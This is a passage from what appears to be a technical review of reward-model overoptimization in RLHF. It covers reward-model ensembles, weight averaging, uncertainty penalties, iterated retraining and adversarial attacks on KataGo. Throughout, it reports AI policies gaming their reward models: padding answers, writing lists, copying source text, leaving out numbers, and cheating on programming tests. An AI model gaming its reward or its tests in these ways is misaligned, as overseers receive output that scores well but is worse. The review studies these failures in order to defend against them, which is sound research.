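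The Auditor would need a new Hacker trained against its final, frozen version. The policy in the second stage does something similar, and it still cheated on 18.4% of the programming tests. But this policy is a fairly weak attacker. When Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker the same kind of reward as the policy, 44% of its attempts produced a verified exploit, compared with 71% under its usual objective.

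## Combining several reward models

Adv-RM uses disagreement between two reward models to find attacks. Developers can also use disagreement without an attacker, by scoring each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining the scores into one reward. A policy then gains less from a trick that works on only one member. This protection depends on the members making different errors.

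### Aggregation rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of *k* members:

$$R_{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{min} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{pen} = R_{mean} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{mean})^2$$

The third rule subtracts λ times the variance, which measures how far apart the scores are. A common alternative is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses.

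| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Exploit of one model | 3.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.61 |
| Exploit of a shared flaw | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

The mean puts the honest answer only 0.1 ahead of the exploit of one model. If further training raised the first model's score for that exploit from 3.0 to 3.4, the exploit's mean would rise to 1.03, above the honest answer's. Its minimum would stay at −0.5 however high that score went. All four rules give the exploit of a shared flaw the highest reward, because all the members give it similarly high scores.

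Conservative rules can also reject good responses. If a response scores 6, 2 and 1, every member rates it above the honest answer, but the variance penalty cuts its reward to 0.67. Taking the minimum avoids this problem, but a single member that underrates a good response is enough to lower its reward.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set. If the first model's scores were all 10 lower, the minimum would always be that model's score, and its exploit would beat the honest answer with a score of −7 against −9. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction to rank responses to the same prompt, since adding a constant to one model's scores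 shifts all the means equally.

### Five reward models trained on the same data

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. They used a gold model with 7 billion weights to compare pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on those comparisons. The five differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. They also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

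The first test used best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models with 44 million weights. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward still peaked and then fell when the ensemble used the mean score. It didn't fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but the experiment stopped at a distance *d* of about 2.9, so it could still peak and fall at larger distances.

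Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization and no notable loss of gold reward when they added a small penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, which lowered the gold reward substantially.

The conservative rules seem to have done better because training on the mean moved the policy towards responses that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Ensembles of four or five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

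This design favours ensembles because the labels contain no systematic bias for the members to learn. The same gold model supplies the labels and scores the results, and the reversed labels are random. The experiment is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors specific to one member, but weak evidence about errors from biased human judgements.

### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and made their ensembles more varied. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The runs at each size differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task to compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

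All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data for each task, but they didn't always reward the same behaviour. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's answers. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

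For best-of-*n* summaries with the 3-billion-weight models and the mean rule, the selected responses beat the starting policy's this often:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the members' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences, as a second judge. It also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, and different pretraining gave a further significant gain on summaries but not on the assistant task. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge did, as expected if the T5 judge shared the members' errors.

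The choice of rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Model size may explain some of the difference. On summaries, conservative rules did slightly better than the mean with the smaller reward models, and Coste and colleagues' main experiments used even smaller models.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

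Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' writing and found several exploits that survived even with different pretraining:

- The assistant wrote lists in about half its answers. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied much more of the original text.
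- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Policies trained on the individual members of the ensemble changed in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but can be overconfident far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same way.

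Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and three reward models learn to add 0.20, 0.21 and 0.19 points for each extra sentence. Ten extra sentences add 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 points. The mean rises by 2.0, but the standard deviation of the added points is only about 0.08. A penalty would have to subtract more than 24 standard deviations to cancel the gain, which would also block many real improvements.

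Language models share errors in other settings too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

### How correlation limits averaging

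Afrin and Shihab analysed how much averaging can help when errors are correlated. They write each member's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. In the simplest case, each member's errors average zero over the candidate responses to a prompt and have the same variance σ². If the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error of the ensemble mean has variance

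$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

With five members and uncorrelated errors, the variance of the average is 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ², the same as for about 1.7 independent members. Adding more members at that correlation cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, an ensemble of four reward models from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation slightly above 0.5 between the models' errors. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another reward model, and that model's own random errors look like errors the four models share.

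Disagreement between members measures a different part of the error. Its expected size is σ²(1 − ρ)(*k* − 1)/*k*, so it shrinks as the correlation grows:

| Correlation, five members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

An ensemble whose members nearly always agree may therefore be the least reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no aggregation rule can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 could mean that the response's true quality is 2 and each model made a small error, or that its true quality is −1 and the models share an error of 3. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

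### What the finite-search guarantee covers

Afrin and Shihab's guarantee is their limit on how far best-of-*n* selection can overstate quality, applied to an ensemble's mean score. Let *v* be the variance of the normal distribution that limits how common large errors in the mean can be. Leaving aside the prompt offset, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this.

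For a single reward model with *v* = 1 and 1,000 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 3.7. An ensemble of five members with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.9, and an unlimited number of members would lower it only to 2.6. Increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

Even with the guarantee, quality may not rise with more candidates, and the chosen response may be no better than a typical one. If true quality varied by only 2 points among the candidates, a limit of 5.8 on the loss wouldn't rule out any of them. The guarantee also requires *v*, which includes the shared error that can't be detected from the members' scores.

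Training a policy is harder because the policy learns to produce responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab extend the guarantee to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have the same limited spread given the search's history so far. A policy that has learned to exploit the ensemble violates this condition. The guarantee is therefore useful for best-of-*n* selection from a fixed policy, but offers little assurance for reinforcement learning.

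They also devised a way to estimate *v* from two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. On grade-school mathematics problems, where a program could check answers exactly, the estimated variance was typically about 0.017. But with 80 prompts, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the resulting limit was valid but useless. A precise enough estimate would have needed around 100,000 pairs of candidates.

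In a related test on the same kind of problem, five reward models chose among 32 candidate answers. Using the mean of their scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test prompts. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty each did so on 10.8%, and the single reward model that had done best beforehand did so on 7.5%. These differences are within the margin of error. The five-member ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated quality less. The policy that wrote the answers was weak and produced a correct candidate on only 41% of prompts, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

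### Cheaper substitutes

Running five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as running one of the same size. A developer could use those resources for a single larger reward model instead. Three methods are meant to provide some of the benefit of several models while running only one network.

**Weight averaging** combines several reward models into one network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the models from one pretrained model and averages their weights. If two models differ only in their reward heads, with weights (2, 1) and (0, 3), the averaged head is (1, 2), and its score is the mean of the two scores. If the models also differ in deeper layers, the score only approximates the mean. The method relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point often stay accurate when averaged.

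Ramé and colleagues report that a policy trained on a reward model with averaged weights won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. They argue that averaging weights reduces the effect of mislabelled comparisons, while averaging scores doesn't. Coste and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since averaging scores improved the gold reward with noisy labels but didn't prevent overoptimization.

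WARM's averaged model returns one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between them. Its members must also share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models are less diverse than models pretrained separately. WARM can therefore replace the mean score of similar models using less compute, but it can't use the variety in pretraining that helped most in their experiments.

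**Uncertainty from the last layer** requires no other reward models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how unfamiliar a response is from its embedding *e*, here the reward model's final hidden state. Their estimate is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, *I* is the identity matrix, and *b* and *c* are constants. Suppose *M* has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the data covers the first direction much better than the second. If *b* is 1, a response with the embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with (0, 1) has 0.5.

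AdvPO trains the policy against the worst reward head that is still plausible given the data. It picks one head for all the policy's responses, so it is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. For example, an error in the second weight that raises the score of a response with features (0, 1) lowers the score of one with features (0, −1) by the same amount, so their average score has no uncertainty. Separate penalties would still subtract 0.5 from each. AdvPO also compares the policy's responses with acceptable reference answers, which keeps this pessimism from steering the policy away from good responses.

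In tests with a gold model, Zhang, Ton and colleagues found that the estimated uncertainty correlated with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. AdvPO outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluation. These experiments are a better reason to trust the estimate than its mathematical guarantee, which assumes an infinitely wide network.

This approach addresses one weakness of ensembles, which is that several reward models may extrapolate in the same way. Its uncertainty estimate still grows as an embedding moves away from the training data. But the estimate measures how unfamiliar a response is, which can differ from the error in its reward. If the preference data contains many flattering answers that people preferred, a flattering answer looks familiar and gets a small penalty. The estimate also fails if the network gives a strange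 response the same embedding as an ordinary one.

**Merged experts** provide variety within one reward model. A mixture-of-experts network has several parallel versions, called experts, of some layers, and sends each token through only some of them. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) starts with eight identical experts, trains them on preference pairs, and averages them into one ordinary network. One of the eight is a shared expert that processes every token. It gets 75% of the weight in the average, and the other seven divide the rest.

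In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that sent each token through the shared expert and four or six of the seven others generally reached higher gold rewards than WARM or four-member ensembles. But the gold reward still fell after its peak. The result depended heavily on the weight given to the shared expert. At 10%, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold reward fell, and at 90%, the final gold reward was the lowest of the four settings tested.

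Merging may weaken the protection. With six active experts, the merged model's gold reward peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. The comparison with an ordinary reward model is also weak, because Fu and Xue's ordinary model was right on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, while their best merged version was right on 57.6%.

### Ensembles of weak classifier defenses

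Researchers had already tried combining defenses for image classifiers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against adaptive attacks. One of them, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. A variance penalty similarly lowers the reward when reward models disagree.

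The attacker can defeat this by finding an image that the classifier mislabels in the same way in all three versions. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colours raised the average L2 change needed for a successful attack from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still too small to notice. Smoothing didn't raise it. Warren He and colleagues found that the combination was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. They also combined three independently developed detectors, and fooling all three took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one. Adversarial examples that fooled one defense often fooled the others too.

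*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many more components, each a classifier trained on images transformed in a different way. It argues that each transformation works better against some attacks than others, so a large and varied set can defend against more attacks. That is plausible for attacks chosen in advance, but an adaptive attacker can search for an image that fools most of the set at once. Tramèr and colleagues also broke the ensemble of networks trained to disagree.

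In RLHF, training a policy on the combined reward also amounts to a search for weaknesses in the whole ensemble. Ensembles have still helped more in RLHF than they have with classifiers, partly because a developer benefits if the gold reward peaks later or higher, even if further training would eventually lower it. The developer needs new judgements from outside the ensemble to correct a flaw that all its members share.

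## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Developers can collect new judgements while the policy trains, by asking people to compare the responses it currently writes. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF. One round has five steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
3. Ask people, or a gold model standing in for them, which response in each pair is better.
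4. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
5. Return to step 1, either with the same policy or with the original one.

The loop resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, with the policy in place of PGD. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and training on the new comparisons teaches the reward model to score them lower. The developer doesn't need a separate attacker, and the new data covers errors that this policy exploits. But the policy is trained to increase reward, not to find errors, so many of the new comparisons may cover responses that the reward model already scored correctly. Each round also needs new labels, whereas an altered image keeps its original label.

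A policy can exploit a flaw so thoroughly that comparing its responses no longer reveals the flaw. Suppose the policy pads every answer and the reward model gives padding a 3-point bonus. Both answers in each new pair are padded, so the bonus cancels out in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the label shows only which padded answer is better. The reward model can keep the bonus no matter how many such pairs people judge. To remove it, people have to compare padded answers with unpadded ones. Adv-RM provides this kind of comparison by pairing each attack with an ordinary response. A developer who retrains the reward model as the policy changes can get such comparisons by sampling from several versions of the policy.

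### Early evidence from games and an assistant

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model kept updating while the agent learned. To test whether the continued updates mattered, the researchers also trained agents with comparisons collected only at the start. On the robot tasks, both versions used 700 comparisons, and a program, rather than people, chose the better clip according to the true reward. The comparisons were therefore equal in number and accuracy but differed in timing.

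The agents whose reward models were trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour had changed since the comparisons were made, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won.

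They collected comparisons more often early in training, and the rate halved each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start but left some comparisons for later behaviour. On Atari, they also trained the reward model before the agent began learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic later used the loop to train an assistant with 52 billion weights, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They first split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy on one reward model, the other gave its responses similar scores at first but lower scores later. They attributed the gap to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses. An optimized policy could supply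 more of these responses to compare.

Their helpfulness data came from three sources. Crowdworkers made 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses and 52,000 of responses chosen by best-of-*n*, usually with *n* at 16. Another 22,000 were of responses from a series of RLHF policies, which the researchers updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. At each update, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they often collected comparisons from several policies at once.

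Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the online data, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the starting model, and the other was an even mixture of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

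This is fairly strong evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. However, a third of the mixture came from best-of-*n* selection, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to data from RLHF policies. The researchers also expect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better.

The final reward model was still not fully reliable, as its predictions didn't match crowdworkers' ratings of the policies. Its accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 74% for pairs from the starting model to 70% for best-of-*n* pairs and 67% for online pairs, because better responses are harder to tell apart.

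Retraining also can't correct the judges' own errors. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, although they were instructed to reward honesty. More comparisons from the same people would train a reward model to score such answers even higher. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

The kind of comparison matters too. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Collecting more data this way would have left the same gap. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

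### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) was the first systematic study of overoptimization in this loop. They used a policy with 410 million weights, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion as the judge. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, which left the policy free to move far from its starting point.

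They varied what each round carried over from the earlier ones:

| Carried over | Options tested | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; samples from every round; everything | Everything |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all rounds' scores; averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting policy | Original policy; previous round's policy; a blend | Original policy |

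In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence under all three preference data options, as long as the policy restarted from the original one. With only the latest data, the fourth reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first, so more data can't explain its improvement. Comparing the current policy's responses must have helped.

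Keeping all the data worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. It requires no extra labels, but the training set grows to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from having more comparisons and how much from covering several policies.

The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round when Wolf and colleagues kept all the data and restarted the policy. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four whichever options they chose. Gao and colleagues estimate that *k* rounds add β*d* log *k* to the gold reward, so the gains would also shrink in their setup. The second round would add 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. But they assume that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst starting point in Wolf and colleagues'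 tests.

They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first. This growing difference is a sign of trouble, but a small difference wouldn't prove that the two models agree, because the comparison ignores which response received which score. If the proxy scores three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the gold model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite.

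With the smaller reward models, combining the models from all rounds into one reward function worked about as well as using only the latest model. A mean still includes part of any error in the earlier models. With the larger reward models, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially and came close to the results from keeping all the data.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from the original policy with the same kind of data improved results every round.

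Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses the policy produces. If the policy now writes a good answer only once in 100,000 attempts, training will seldom reward one, even with a perfect reward model.

The blended option averaged the policy's weights from the start and end of the previous round. It improved steadily on average but couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. It worked better with larger reward models, perhaps because they did less damage in the early rounds. Restarting from the original policy avoids damage from earlier rounds but also discards what the policy learned in them.

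The study supports the loop under favourable conditions. The judge's standard never changed, and the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The policy and reward models were also tiny compared with current ones.

### Cycling between exploits

Repeated retraining doesn't have to converge. Suppose people like answers of medium length, and a very simple reward model scores each answer as *w* times its length. The rounds could go as follows:

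1. At first *w* is positive, so the policy writes very long answers.
2. People compare pairs of long answers and prefer the shorter one each time. Retraining on these pairs alone makes *w* negative.
3. The policy now writes very short answers, and people prefer the longer one in each pair.
4. Retraining on the new pairs makes *w* positive again, and the policy returns to very long answers.

In each round, the reward model loses what it learned in the previous one. Training it on the comparisons from every round would pull *w* towards zero and stop the swings. This reward model still couldn't represent a preference for medium length, but a more flexible one could learn it from the same comparisons.

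Wolf and colleagues relate this problem to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A reward model is stable in this sense if training a policy on it, and then retraining the reward model on that policy's responses, leaves the reward model unchanged. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

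RLHF generally violates the last condition. In the example, a tiny change in *w* from positive to negative reverses the policy's behaviour. The KL penalty determines how strongly the policy responds to changes in reward. If one response scores *r* points more than another, full optimization multiplies its odds by e^(*r*/β). A difference of 0.001 multiplies them by about 22,000 when β is 0.0001, but by only 1.01 when β is 0.1. Real training usually stops before full optimization, so this calculation exaggerates the swings. A larger penalty should still reduce them.

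### Attack and retraining in Go

Go is a useful test of repeated attack and retraining because the rules decide who wins, so every label is correct and needs no human judgment. An opponent may play any legal move, so robustness in Go, as in text, can't be defined as resisting changes smaller than a fixed limit. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead judged robustness by how much compute it takes to train a winning attacker and whether the defender makes blunders that people would avoid.

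They studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than people. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues had published an attack that beat it in 97% of games. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Amateurs can beat the attacking program. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

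KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested two later versions of KataGo trained this way, and two other defenses. For the first of these other defenses, they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained from scratch, to find out whether the architecture caused the weakness.

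The table gives the win rates of new attackers. The compute column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier networks it started from, with the total for the defended system. Visits are search steps per move, and more visits make the defender stronger.

| Defense | Attack | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
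| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

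The compute share of the vision transformer's attacker is high because it started from an attacker already trained against KataGo, while the transformer itself had little training. In the other rows, the attacker needed much less compute than the defender. A copy of the defender would win about half its games, so an attacker should never need more than 100% of the defender's compute to reach an even score. Most of these attackers won more than half their games with 5% to 26% of the defender's compute, at least when the defender's search was limited.

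All but one of the attacks were variants of the ring attack that differed in the ring or the stones inside it. The exception, the gift attack, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. People can defend against all the ring variants in nearly the same way, but training KataGo against some of them didn't protect it from others.

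Training did work against attacks that stayed the same. After KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the first new ring attack to its training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the larger-ring attacker, which won most of its games against the retrained KataGo.

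KataGo showed little sign of forgetting or cycling. Each new version could usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds when it used at least 16 visits. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, which Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned but think probably helped. Wolf and colleagues similarly had the best results when they kept all the old comparisons. Keeping old data seems to stop old exploits from working again, but it didn't protect KataGo from new variants.

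In three of the nine rounds, the defenders also looked safer than they were. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight won few games against defenders with at least 16 visits, but the last round's attacker later beat the same defenders even at high visits. The earlier attackers had probably become stuck during training. This is a reason not to stop when an attack fails, which is what Adv-RM's developers did after two rounds.

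The nine rounds did bring some protection. The separate attacker lost nearly all its games once KataGo used 4,096 visits, and another with 9% of the defender's compute did little better. But the hardened version had become weaker in ordinary games, and the original KataGo beat it 66% of the time when both used 4,096 visits.

These results are strong evidence that a few rounds of retraining won't make a reward model robust to every new attacker, since retraining didn't achieve this even in Go, which offers perfect labels and a clear objective. They are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a reward model only has to withstand the policy under training, not any opponent someone trains later.

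### The cost of new labels

In Go, most of the compute went into training the attackers, which took 5,114 GPU-days over nine rounds, compared with 282 for the defenders. In iterated RLHF, the policy serves as the attacker and the developer has to train it anyway, but people have to judge its responses in every round.

Judging short clips is cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. An assistant's answers take longer to judge. Anthropic's 22,000 online comparisons would have taken more than 700 hours if each one took two minutes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, calls iterated training effective but expensive and time-consuming.

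With a fixed labelling budget, a developer must also choose between more rounds and more labels per round. For example, the developer could split 20,000 comparisons into four rounds of 5,000 or twenty rounds of 1,000. More rounds keep the reward model closer to the current policy, but people have fewer chances to notice a rare exploit in each round. Training also has to stop more often to wait for labels.

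Using a language model as the judge removes most of this cost, but the policy can exploit the judge's errors too. Retraining would make this worse by teaching the reward model to reproduce those errors.

Programming tasks need fewer human judgements because automated tests can check the answers, but models can learn to cheat on the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers of leading models have described efforts to detect and prevent this cheating, known as reward hacking, during training. When a policy exploits a faulty test, the developer may be able to fix the test instead of collecting new comparisons.
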